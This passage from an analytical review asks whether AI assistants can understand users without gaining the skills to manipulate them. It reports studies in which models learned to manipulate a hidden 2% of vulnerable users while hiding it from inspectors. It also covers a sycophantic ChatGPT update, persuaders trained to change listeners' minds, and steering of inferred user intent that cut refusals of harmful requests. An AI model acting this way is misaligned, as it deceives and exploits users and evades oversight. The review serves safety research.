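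Ratings of persuasiveness fell after participants learned about the sensors. But participants always learned this halfway through, so the ratings may have fallen just because participants were getting tired of arguing.

If the effect is real, a ban on stored profiles wouldn't prevent it, because the chatbot needed no information about a person's past, only about how her body was reacting at that moment.

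### What the large trials leave untested

The personal data in the 2025 trials consisted of an opinion, a short explanation and nine survey answers, much less than Dana's assistant could learn from a year of her transactions and messages. More detailed data might make a much larger difference.

In both sets of experiments, people also talked only to strangers, usually for less than 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone familiar can be unusually effective, and that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. Dana might dismiss a stranger's advice but trust an assistant that had helped her for six months.

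A more basic limitation is that the trials tested only persuasion by argument. The models tried to change people's opinions on public policy, where it is natural to cite statistics. Someone selling boots to Dana at midnight can do without 25 checkable claims if he knows that she wants the boots and when she is likely to buy them. The trials couldn't measure the value of good timing, because everyone talked to the AI at a scheduled time.

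Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose personal data made an AI 21.5 points more persuasive with 2% of people and no more persuasive with anyone else. The average gain would be 0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43 points, which is what the researchers found in 2025. There is no evidence that the gain was distributed this way, but a small average doesn't rule it out.

The trials are therefore good evidence that an AI can be very persuasive without details about the person it is addressing, but much weaker evidence that giving it those details is harmless.

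### Finding the few users who give in

Some AI systems have learned to treat a small minority of users differently without profiles of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Most of these users rewarded good behaviour, but some, called "gameable", gave high ratings to harmful replies. For example, a user struggling with addiction might reward a chatbot for encouraging him to take drugs.

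The models learned to manipulate gameable users even when those users made up only 2% of the total. They identified these users from the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to detect, since an inspector who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 67% chance of seeing no gameable users.

The researchers used another language model to filter out harmful replies during training. This helped in some cases but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

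These experiments used small models by today's standards, and simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. But a similar incentive has since affected a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The incident shows that users' ratings can teach a widely used model to flatter people, but it doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable users.

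The 2024 experiments are a serious problem for population-level modelling. Training on many users can teach a system which tactics work on each type of person, and it may be able to recognise someone's type from a few sentences. Developers who want a system to hold no model of an individual would therefore have to restrict what it infers during a conversation as well as what it stores. These inferences are part of the user model in the system's internal activations, which are harder to control than a database.

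A population-level model can also include weaknesses that whole groups share, such as the ones due to age, disability or economic situation that the EU's AI Act covers.

### Simulating a particular person

Emulating a specific person is the clearest example of what a population-level model is supposed to prevent, but current emulations vary greatly in how closely they match the person.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the researchers also measured how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The simulations matched participants' answers 85% as often as the participants did themselves. If a participant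 repeated 80% of her answers, a simulation with that accuracy would match 68% of her answers.

Simulations based only on demographic facts reached 71% on the same measure, so facts such as age and sex could predict much of what the interviews seemed to reveal about each person.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used detailed personal data to build "digital twins" of people and compared the twins with the originals in 19 studies. The twins matched people's answers with 75% accuracy, but simulations based only on demographics did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, though it improved with more personal information.

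Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 90% of people say they would like to save more, a program that always answers yes will be right 90% of the time without any information about how people differ. To test pitches on a copy of Dana, someone would need to know how she differs from other people, and a correlation of 0.2 suggests that the twins captured little of how individuals differ.

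Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead used data from a population to train Centaur, the model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The data included more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur gave a typical probability of about 64% to the choices of people outside its training data, and it outperformed specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

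Centaur also predicts each choice from the same person's earlier choices in the experiment, so it can adapt to an individual after a few decisions, even though it starts with no information about her. This weakens the distinction between population-level and individual-level models, because a good model of people in general may need only a little evidence about someone to become a fairly good model of her.

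None of these accuracy figures measures whether a message that works on a simulation will also work on the real person. To test that, researchers would have to choose messages by trying them on simulations, then compare the results with those of messages chosen for people in general. Until someone shows that the simulations help, the persuasion reward model is a better-tested way to try out messages in advance, and it models people in general rather than individuals.

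### What averaging costs

A population-level model also serves people less well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives an example in which 60% of a model's raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. If developers train the model on the average, it will learn to be direct, and the other 40% will get answers they don't like.

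The problem grows with the number of preferences. Suppose people also divide 60 to 40 over formality and over the amount of detail, and that all three preferences are unrelated. Only about 22% of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would then be in the majority on all three. The paper cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on the LaMP benchmark, although doing better on a benchmark isn't the same as serving someone's considered values.

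The paper treats the risk of manipulation as serious, but argues that averaging is itself manipulation because it pushes everyone towards the majority's preferences. This is unconvincing, because an answer that suits somebody else fails to serve Dana but doesn't bypass her judgement the way a well-timed sales pitch might.

Its more useful suggestion is to adapt tone, format and level of detail to each user while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. Personalising answers about values or emotionally charged subjects would require extra safeguards. Users could see what the system had learned about them, and correct or delete it.

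This would give Dana much of the benefit at a lower risk, but the safe category still carries some risk. The paper acknowledges that a system can infer someone's health, finances and political views from seemingly harmless preferences, including how they like to communicate. If Dana asks for shorter answers late at night, her assistant learns something about both her style and when she is tired.

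Developers might hope to avoid individual profiles by telling a population-level model which group a user belongs to. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with open reward models. She compared seven with survey answers from 60 demographic groups and found that they consistently matched some groups better than others. The models also favoured different stereotypes. For every demographic group in the test, one model preferred sentences that fit the stereotype to sentences that contradicted it.

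Elle then tried three ways of steering the reward models, such as adding a description of the target group to the prompt. The effects were small, at 0.064, 0.148 and 0.086 on a standard scale, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. Some also became more likely to reward stereotypes. She collected most of her data in 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

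For the models she tested, a label such as "woman under 35" would be a poor substitute for asking Dana what she wants. The label would reveal less about her than a full profile, but it could also lead the assistant to stereotype her.

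## Whether understanding instructions requires the skills that manipulation uses

Asking Dana what she wants helps only if her assistant understands the answer. A restricted human model is meant to preserve that ability. But if following instructions and manipulating people depend on the same skill, developers can't leave out that skill and still have an assistant that follows instructions.

### What an instruction can require

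Some instructions demand much more knowledge of the speaker than others. Here are five that Dana might give, starting with the least demanding:

| What the assistant needs | Dana's instruction | What it has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional word meaning | "Move $200 to savings on the first of the month." | Nothing beyond the words |
| Shared concepts | "Cut back on treats." | What people count as a treat |
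| The speaker's intention | "Could you do something about the gym?" | That she wants to cancel her membership |
| The speaker's false beliefs | "Put the $40 I'm saving on the gym towards my phone bill." | That she thinks she has cancelled, but the payments continue |
| A prediction of her reaction | "Remind me about the budget in whatever way will get me to stick to it." | Which reminders work on her |

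An assistant that can only move $200 on request knows nothing about Dana that a shop could use. The request for effective reminders, by contrast, requires a response model. For requests between these two, the same knowledge can be used to help Dana or to exploit her. If an assistant notices that Dana is wrong about the gym, it can tell her, but a dishonest gym that noticed could keep quiet and go on charging her.

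An assistant often needs less than the table suggests. It could ask Dana which reminders she would like, and it could find her mistake about the gym by comparing what she said with her bank records. But if it asked about every unclear request, she would probably stop using it.

### Word meanings contain facts about people

Even learning ordinary words may involve reasoning about speakers. Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013), in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, model people who learn what words literally mean by working out how others use them. Suppose a child sees a ball and an unfamiliar toy, and someone asks her for "the dax". A speaker who wanted the ball would have said "ball", so "dax" probably means the other toy. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, cite research in which children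 of about three guessed the meaning of a new word by this kind of inference.

This reasoning may matter only while someone is learning the word, so a system could perhaps keep the vocabulary and drop the reasoning. The vocabulary is harder to make safe, because words like "treat", "splurge" and "guilt trip" describe human weaknesses. If Dana tells her assistant not to be pushy, it has to know which messages put pressure on people, such as ones with a countdown clock. A system with no idea of manipulation couldn't follow an instruction to avoid it.

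Developers can still limit how detailed an assistant's knowledge of people is. To understand "pushy", it has to know that countdown clocks put pressure on people, but not how well they work, on whom, or when.

### How a hearer works out what a speaker means

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Goodman and Frank describe, turns an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice into mathematics. Hearers assume that speakers choose their words sensibly, and use that assumption to infer what the speaker meant by them.

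Suppose you see three faces. One is plain, one has glasses, and one has glasses and a hat. A woman says "my friend has glasses", and you know that the only other thing she could have said was "my friend has a hat". Most people think she means the face with only glasses, even though the sentence is also true of the face with both. If she had meant that one, she would probably have mentioned the hat.

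The model has three parts:

- a literal hearer, who believes whatever the words say: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ [u is true of w] × P(w)
- a speaker, who wants the literal hearer to reach the truth: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × log P_Lit(w | u))
- a pragmatic hearer, who reasons about that speaker: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world, u is what the speaker says, and P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. The part in square brackets is 1 if u is true of w and 0 if it isn't. The symbol ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The number α represents how reliably the speaker chooses the most informative words.

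With α = 1 and three equally likely faces, the calculation goes as follows:

1. On hearing "hat", the literal hearer is certain that the friend is the face with both. On hearing "glasses", he gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2.
2. If her friend has only glasses, the speaker must say "glasses". If her friend has both, "hat" has a weight of 1 and "glasses" a weight of 1/2, so she says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third.
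3. On hearing "glasses", the pragmatic hearer compares 1 with 1/3. After scaling, the face with only glasses gets 3/4 and the face with both gets 1/4.

A more careful speaker strengthens the inference. With α = 4, the hearer would be about 94% sure she meant the face with only glasses.

The model has some experimental support. In one set of experiments with geometric shapes, people divided $100 between the possible answers. The model's predictions closely matched their average bets, once the researchers had measured which shapes people expected a speaker to mention anyway.

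The same reasoning applies to Dana's request to save "a little bit more". If she had wanted a harsh budget, she could have said "as much as possible", so she probably wants a gentler one.

### One model of the hearer, two uses

To understand the word "glasses", you imagine a speaker who is predicting what a hearer will believe. The model that interprets instructions therefore contains a small response model.

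Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, show how little has to change to turn this speaker into a persuader. They give her a second goal, which is to make the hearer believe w\*, whether or not it is true:

U = log P_Lit(w | u) + β × log P_Lit(w\* | u)

U replaces log P_Lit(w | u) in the speaker's formula, and β represents how much the speaker cares about persuading. If β = 0, she is the ordinary informative speaker. Both terms use the same literal hearer, so someone who can predict how words will inform a person can also predict how the same words will mislead them.

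In the example with three faces, suppose the friend has glasses and a hat, but the speaker wants you to pick the face with only glasses. The word "hat" would rule that face out, so she always says "glasses" if β is above 0. This is true of the friend, but if you trust her, you give the wrong face a probability of 3/4.

If you know her goal, you can use the same model to protect yourself. She would have said "glasses" whichever of the two faces was her friend's, so the word is no longer evidence for either, and you go back to a probability of 1/2 for each.

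Barnett and colleagues tested whether people reason like this in a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that a judge cannot see. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

Of 723 participants, about two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants acted as the judge and saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", they leaned toward the opposite conclusion, with an average rating of 34.7 on a 100-point scale where 50 means undecided. The other participants averaged 50.1. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they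 paid. But the result fits the idea that people discount what a speaker says when they know she wants something.

An assistant that reads a shop's emails for Dana needs this ability. If the shop's only praise for a pair of boots is that they come in a nice box, the assistant should infer that the shop has nothing better to say about them. Without a model of persuasive speakers, it would take every sales pitch at face value. Removing an assistant's knowledge of persuasion could therefore make it easier for others to exploit Dana through the assistant.

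### What exploitation needs beyond this

A persuader needs a goal that differs from informing the hearer. This is a matter of incentives, and withholding knowledge doesn't change it.

Exploiting someone's biases also requires knowledge that the model leaves out. The literal hearer never gets tired, frightened or impatient. He reads a countdown clock only as a statement that an offer ends at midnight. An assistant with only this model of Dana could mislead her by choosing which true things to say, but it couldn't predict that the clock would break her resolve. The model predicts only her beliefs, not what she will do or how her wants might change.

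This gives Gorman and Armstrong's proposal some support. A system could predict what people will conclude from its words while knowing little about their biases. It might still mislead people, but it would lack many of the skills a good salesperson uses.

Some forms of speech, such as exaggeration, make this harder. Suppose Dana says "I'm never buying anything again" after a bad month. Goodman and Frank describe a version of the model that handles exaggeration by assuming the speaker may want to convey a feeling rather than a fact. The assistant can then work out that Dana is upset and doesn't plan to stop buying food. But knowing that she is upset could also help someone who wanted to sell her comfort.

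A skilled persuader may have to reason further than an ordinary speaker. If hearers are suspicious of strong arguments, she might hold back her best one to look neutral, which requires her to model a hearer who is trying to guess her motives. Ordinary interpretation seems to need fewer layers of reasoning. In most of the experiments Goodman and Frank review, people did no better than chance on problems that required more layers, though one line of work found deeper reasoning in about 15% of participants. Developers might therefore be able to limit how many layers a system uses without harming its understanding much, but a shallow model would still be enough to produce simple misleading statements like "my friend has glasses".

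### Commitments instead of intentions

Geurts (2019), in *Communication as commitment sharing*, argues that communication is mainly a matter of negotiating commitments, not of conveying intentions and beliefs. This challenges the assumption made so far that understanding people means working out what is in their minds. On his view, the speaker makes a commitment to the hearer in every speech act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", and both then know that he has committed himself to feeding it.

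Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, calls the opposing view intentionalism. Intentionalists hold that performing a speech act means acting with an intention to affect the hearer, and that different kinds of speech act involve different intended effects. This view fits the Rational Speech Acts model well and makes ordinary speech look much more like persuasion.

*Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?* (Rakoczy and Behne, 2019) points out that young children pose a problem for intentionalism. On intentionalist accounts like Grice's, even a simple conversation requires people to reason about what others think about their thoughts. Young children talk even though they don't appear to be able to do this.

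If Geurts is right, an assistant might do much of its work by keeping a record of commitments. When Dana says "keep restaurants under $450 a month" and the assistant agrees, it adds that commitment to the record. It can then act on the commitment without modeling how she will feel about it.

The record is less useful for events she didn't plan for. If a friend's birthday dinner would take her to $460, the entry shows that this is over her limit. Whether she would want to make an exception depends on why she set the limit. The assistant could ask her, but it first has to recognise that the case is worth asking about.

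### Evidence from autism research

Autism research offers some evidence on whether people can interpret language without relying on theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe, want and intend. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind in Pragmatic Language* (Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos, 2017) distinguishes linguistic pragmatics, which requires vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of how people normally talk, from social pragmatics, which also requires theory of mind.

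In one test of linguistic pragmatics, a child sees a picture in which all the apples are inside boxes and hears "some of the apples are inside the boxes". The sentence is true but odd, because "all" would be more informative. The speaker can see the picture too, so the child hardly has to think about what the speaker knows. In research that Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos review, autistic children noticed the problem as often as other children did, and those with higher verbal IQs noticed it more often.

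They also describe a comparison of how well children understood metaphors and idioms. Autistic children without a language impairment did as well as typically developing children, while children with a language impairment did worse whether or not they were autistic. Language skills and world knowledge predicted the results, but theory of mind didn't.

Irony is different. In one story, a boy called David drops eggs into cake batter with their shells on, and his father says, "What a clever boy you are, David!" To understand the remark, a child has to realise that David's father doesn't believe what he is saying. *Language in autism*, a review, reports that almost all scholars think understanding irony requires theory of mind.

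The apples example resembles the three faces, since in both cases the hearer can reason from what the speaker didn't say. But a child may have just learned that "some" usually means "not all". In that case, the Rational Speech Acts model can give the right answer without describing how the child reached it. *Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, another review, adds that many autistic children can understand idioms and metaphors if someone explicitly teaches them the definitions. An AI might likewise learn much of pragmatic interpretation as convention, without simulating speakers and hearers.

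Other research suggests a closer connection. *Social Communication and Theory of Mind in Boys with Autism* found that theory-of-mind scores correlated with pragmatic judgement in all four groups it tested, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.56. *Theory of Mind Profiles in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* quotes the conclusion that the two skills are "so fused that they cannot be separable". The correlations don't support a conclusion that strong, because they don't show that one skill requires the other.

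Evidence from adults is mixed. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* (Forbes Schieche, Mahal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on two pragmatic tests didn't correlate with scores on a standard theory-of-mind test among 199 adults. That test asks people to judge mental states from pictures of eyes, so it may be a poor measure of whether they can follow someone's false beliefs. The paper also cites brain-imaging studies in which indirect replies activated regions associated with theory of mind. In one of those studies, inferences from particular words such as "some" didn't activate these regions.

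The evidence therefore supports a partial separation, but developers can't use that separation to sort sentences into safe and unsafe groups. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos stress that whether theory of mind is needed depends on the situation. If Dana says "some of my bills are due this week", she may mean that the others aren't, or she may have checked only half of them. To tell which, the assistant has to consider what she knows.

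### Systems that infer goals from words and actions

In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented an assistant that follows ambiguous instructions by combining what a person says with what she does. It treats her as a cooperative planner who tells it about a shared plan. For each goal she might have, it estimates how likely she would be to act as she did and, using a language model, how likely she would be to give that instruction. If Dana has put three plates on the table and asks for "the forks", such an assistant can infer that she wants three.

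This requires a model of how goals lead to actions and words, but not of how to change the person's goals. It resembles the cooperative games between a human and a robot described earlier. The assistant still learns about π, though, which Gorman and Armstrong consider a source of power over people.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) describes two approaches in later systems. Some systems ask questions to find out what a person intends, usually to help her. Others infer her mental state from the conversation alone, which is useful when communication is limited or takes many resources. *ToMAP* places persuasion in the second group because the two sides are adversaries, not partners. An assistant that asks Dana what she wants can work without some of the skill a persuader needs, and she can see what it is trying to learn.

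A language model can also be good at identifying what a speaker wants but worse at tracking what a listener wants. In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about conversations in which one person persuades another. GPT-4o identified what the persuader wanted 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for people. But it identified what the listener wanted, which could change during the conversation, only 50.1% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. The other seven models scored between 61% and 71% on the questions about the listener.

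The questions about the persuader were easier, since guessing would get half of them right, compared with a third of those about the listener. All eight models are also old. Still, GPT-4o's results show that a system can be good at recognising a stated goal but worse at following how influence changes someone.

### A persuader that doesn't ask

Persuasion might not require much theory of mind either. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game that tests planning theory of mind, which is a persuader's ability to find out what someone knows and wants, then use it to change her choice.

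The target chooses between three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. There are nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C but would prefer B if she knew all nine facts. She chooses A only if she learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others.

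Suppose the target likes fast development and safety. The persuader can tell her that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, and she will switch to A. But if he also mentions B's advantages, she will choose B. A persuader who picks facts at random succeeds at most about 7.5% of the time.

The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and chose whatever best fitted its assigned values. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it.

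Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They then ran two more experiments with human targets. In one, the targets played the role of someone with assigned values. In the other, they used their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal:

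| Target | Human persuader, hidden | o3, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 was excellent when it could see the target's state of mind and no better than chance when it couldn't. When that was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. The earlier o1-preview had shown the same pattern.

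With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only when the target's state of mind was revealed. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game but succeeded half the time. It mostly supplied facts, as the models did in the large persuasion trials.

The researchers also worked out what the rational program would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human persuaders succeeded with 34% of people and would also have persuaded the program 2% of the time. People must therefore have responded to something other than the two crucial facts.

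This wasn't necessarily manipulation. In the experiment with assigned values, targets never made a worse choice than the program would have. They made the same choice 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and a better one 19% of the time. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, whereas people may have been happy to go along with the persuader. Targets with their own values could also change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

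Some of the results come from few games. The 94% figure is based on only 18, and the researchers excluded more than half of the trials with people's own values, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match her survey answers. o3's failure against the program also doesn't prove that it can't reason about minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it may have struggled with planning over several steps, or with a target that was less cooperative than people usually are. They didn't test newer models, which may ask better questions.

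The results are partly discouraging for restricted human models. They suggest that a system could remain persuasive even if developers removed its ability to investigate a person's mind. Withholding information about the target reduced o3's success from 65% to 6% against the program, but only from 66% to 51% against people with assigned values, which wasn't a significant drop. With people's own values, success fell from 94% to 43%, but that result wasn't significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusion rules.

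### Adding a model of the listener

Han and colleagues tried the reverse, giving a persuader more information about its listener. They took small language models of about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and added two components. The first lists likely objections to the persuader's claim. The second, a separate program, reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the listener agrees with each objection.

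They then trained the persuader with reinforcement learning. The listener was another language model, which rated its agreement with the claim and with its opposite after each turn. The persuader's reward was the share of the listener's remaining disagreement that the persuader removed. Moving the listener's agreement from 20% to 40% gives a reward of 0.25, because it removes 20 of the remaining 80 points. Moving it from 60% to 80% gives 0.5.

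The table shows how far the persuader based on Qwen2.5-3B shifted the opinion of the model it had trained against, averaged over three sets of topics:

| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | 8.4 |
| Untrained, with information about the listener | 8.2 |
| Trained without the two components | 14.7 |
| Trained with a list of objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with both components | 19.2 |
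| Trained with both, but without their information in the test | 14.5 |

Knowing the listener's attitudes made no useful difference until training rewarded the persuader for changing the listener's mind. This supports the case for restricting incentives, because the same information was harmless in a system that hadn't learned to use it. But it also shows that a model of the listener can make a persuader considerably stronger. The listener's actual attitudes produced a shift of 19.4 points, and predicted attitudes worked about as well.

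The benefit didn't always carry over to other listeners. Against Llama 3.1, the Qwen persuader with both components did slightly worse than the one trained without them. All the listeners in these tests were language models. Human experts could usually tell from a conversation how strongly the listener said it agreed, but that doesn't show the same arguments would persuade people.

ToMAP's model of the listener is easy to remove because most of it is a separate program. Removing its predictions and the list of objections lowered the trained persuader's score by 4.7 points. The persuader was still much more persuasive than the untrained model, so a good deal of what it had learned about persuasion was in the language model itself. Han and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could remove that too, or whether the model would still follow instructions afterwards.

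## Whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated inside a trained model

Developers who wanted to remove persuasion from a language model without removing its knowledge of what people want would have to find the persuasion first, and the two would have to be stored separately. Dana's savings goal and her weakness for countdown clocks might depend on different parameters. They might also activate different neurons, the small units that each contribute one number to the model's activations, or lie along different directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. In each case, the two kinds of knowledge are separable if deleting one leaves the model about as good at using the other.

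Researchers have three main tools for testing whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the user's income, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, it shows that the activations contain that information. Steering means adding a vector to the activations, and if the model's behaviour changes as expected, that suggests the model can use the information. Ablation means deleting or overwriting part of the network. It tests separability more directly, but only if researchers also measure the abilities that should have survived.

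### Reading and rewriting the user model

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to extract what a language model believes about its user. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether her income is low, middle or high.
2. A small trained component compresses the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers.
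3. Another component inserts those numbers into a second copy of the model, which sees the questions but not the conversation.
4. Training adjusts the two components until the second copy gives the same answers as the original.

The second copy receives no other information about the user, so the 128 numbers have to encode the model's beliefs about her. The researchers used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model misbehave. They tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 13 attributes, including gender, education, emotional state, intent and trust in AI.

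Probes could read the model's beliefs from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activations. The researchers could also change those beliefs. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size.

These beliefs affect what the model does. Shifting the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, even though the requests were the same. Random changes, or a change to the user's inferred gender, lowered refusals only to 87%.

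The results on separation are less encouraging. Steering one attribute also changed the model's answers about the others 37% of the time. In all three models, four attributes lay almost along a single direction: the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance for AI errors and style of interaction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An assistant needs some idea of a user's intent to decide whether to help her. But intent lay in nearly the same direction as trust in AI and tolerance for errors, which suggest how far an assistant could mislead her.

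The overlap may partly reflect the data. More than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, whose supposed users probably seem hostile, distrustful and ill-intentioned at once. The researchers found each direction by comparing averages, for example between sceptical and trusting users, so attributes that usually occur together will appear to share a direction even if the model represents them separately. A better test would include polite fraudsters and rude people with innocent requests. The 13 attributes also don't include values like Dana's wish for a savings cushion, or specific weaknesses like her susceptibility to countdown clocks.

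Deleting a user's details from a model may cause it to fall back on default assumptions. Holmov and colleagues found that user representations clustered tightly around a default user, whom all three models represented as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. An assistant that lost its information about Dana might respond to her as if she fit this default.

Some knowledge can be separated more cleanly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose roles they could interpret. Some represented Texas, and others made the model more likely to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a capital, but of a different state.

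They also applied the method to user modelling and found neurons associated with the user's inferred gender. Gender is a much simpler fact than how someone responds to pressure. "Texas" is a single named item, whereas Dana's susceptibility to countdown clocks combines facts about her, the boots, the time of day and how deadlines affect people.

A model also has expectations about users before a conversation begins. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI. Each copy's documents differed only in the motive they attributed to users, such as helping others or exploiting them. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to the users behind 78% of harmless requests, while the other copies did so for at most 2%.

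All the copies did about equally well on general benchmarks, so it seems possible to change a model's beliefs about people without much damage to its other abilities. But the copy given text about exploitative AI users also expressed less trust in people generally and rated the world as less good and less safe. Developers who edited a model's beliefs about one kind of person would have to check whether its beliefs about everyone else changed too.

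### Looking for theory of mind and persuasion

If theory of mind occupied its own small part of a model, developers could at least remove it and see what happened. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to find such a part. In one of their test stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she has only read the label, the model has to work out that she expects chocolate.

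The researchers estimated how much each parameter mattered to such stories and excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then overwrote the rest with an average value, never changing more than five parameters in 100,000. The table shows the average score on the stories and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

| Model | Story score before | Story score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
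| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 50.9 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Random changes had no such effect, so the method had found something important, though probably not theory of mind. Except for Jamba, the models also became worse at repeating a text they had just read, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The parameters were closely tied to how these models keep track of word positions. Jamba handles position differently, and overwriting the parameters the method found in it did no harm.

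The scores for individual stories also suggest trouble following a story more than an inability to understand Sam. When the label on the bag was wrong, Llama-3.1-8B's score barely changed, from 68.5 to 67.0. When the label was right, its score fell from 80.5 to 64.5, even though nobody in that version has a false belief. The table may exaggerate the usual effect, because Wu and colleagues reported whichever setting hurt the story scores most. Their results show only that this method didn't separate theory of mind from language, not that the two are inseparable.

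Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for persuasion itself. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations, using about 100 invented conversations for each category, then tested the probes on other conversations, including some in which one person asked another to donate to charity. Llama read the conversations but did none of the persuading.

The probes could often detect whether the listener had been persuaded. In the charity conversations, they did best near the middle, when people usually said whether they would give. But in one conversation that ended in refusal, the probe's estimate of the chance that persuasion had succeeded rose when someone said "Have a nice day!" The probes also detected fairly well whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, measured by their agreement with another language model. They detected the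 listener's personality less reliably.

This shows that a model's activations contain information about persuasion, but nobody removed that information to test which other abilities the model would lose. There is also reason to expect the two kinds of knowledge to overlap, because a probe can detect successful persuasion from signs of agreement, and Dana's assistant has to recognize agreement when she accepts a savings plan.

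### Stereotypes and facts about gender

The closest thing to a direct test of separability involves gender in language models. A model completes "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she" because of what "woman" means. If it completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" the same way, the completion reflects a stereotype. Developers want to remove the stereotype and keep the meaning, much as a restricted human model would leave out knowledge of people's weaknesses and keep knowledge of their values.

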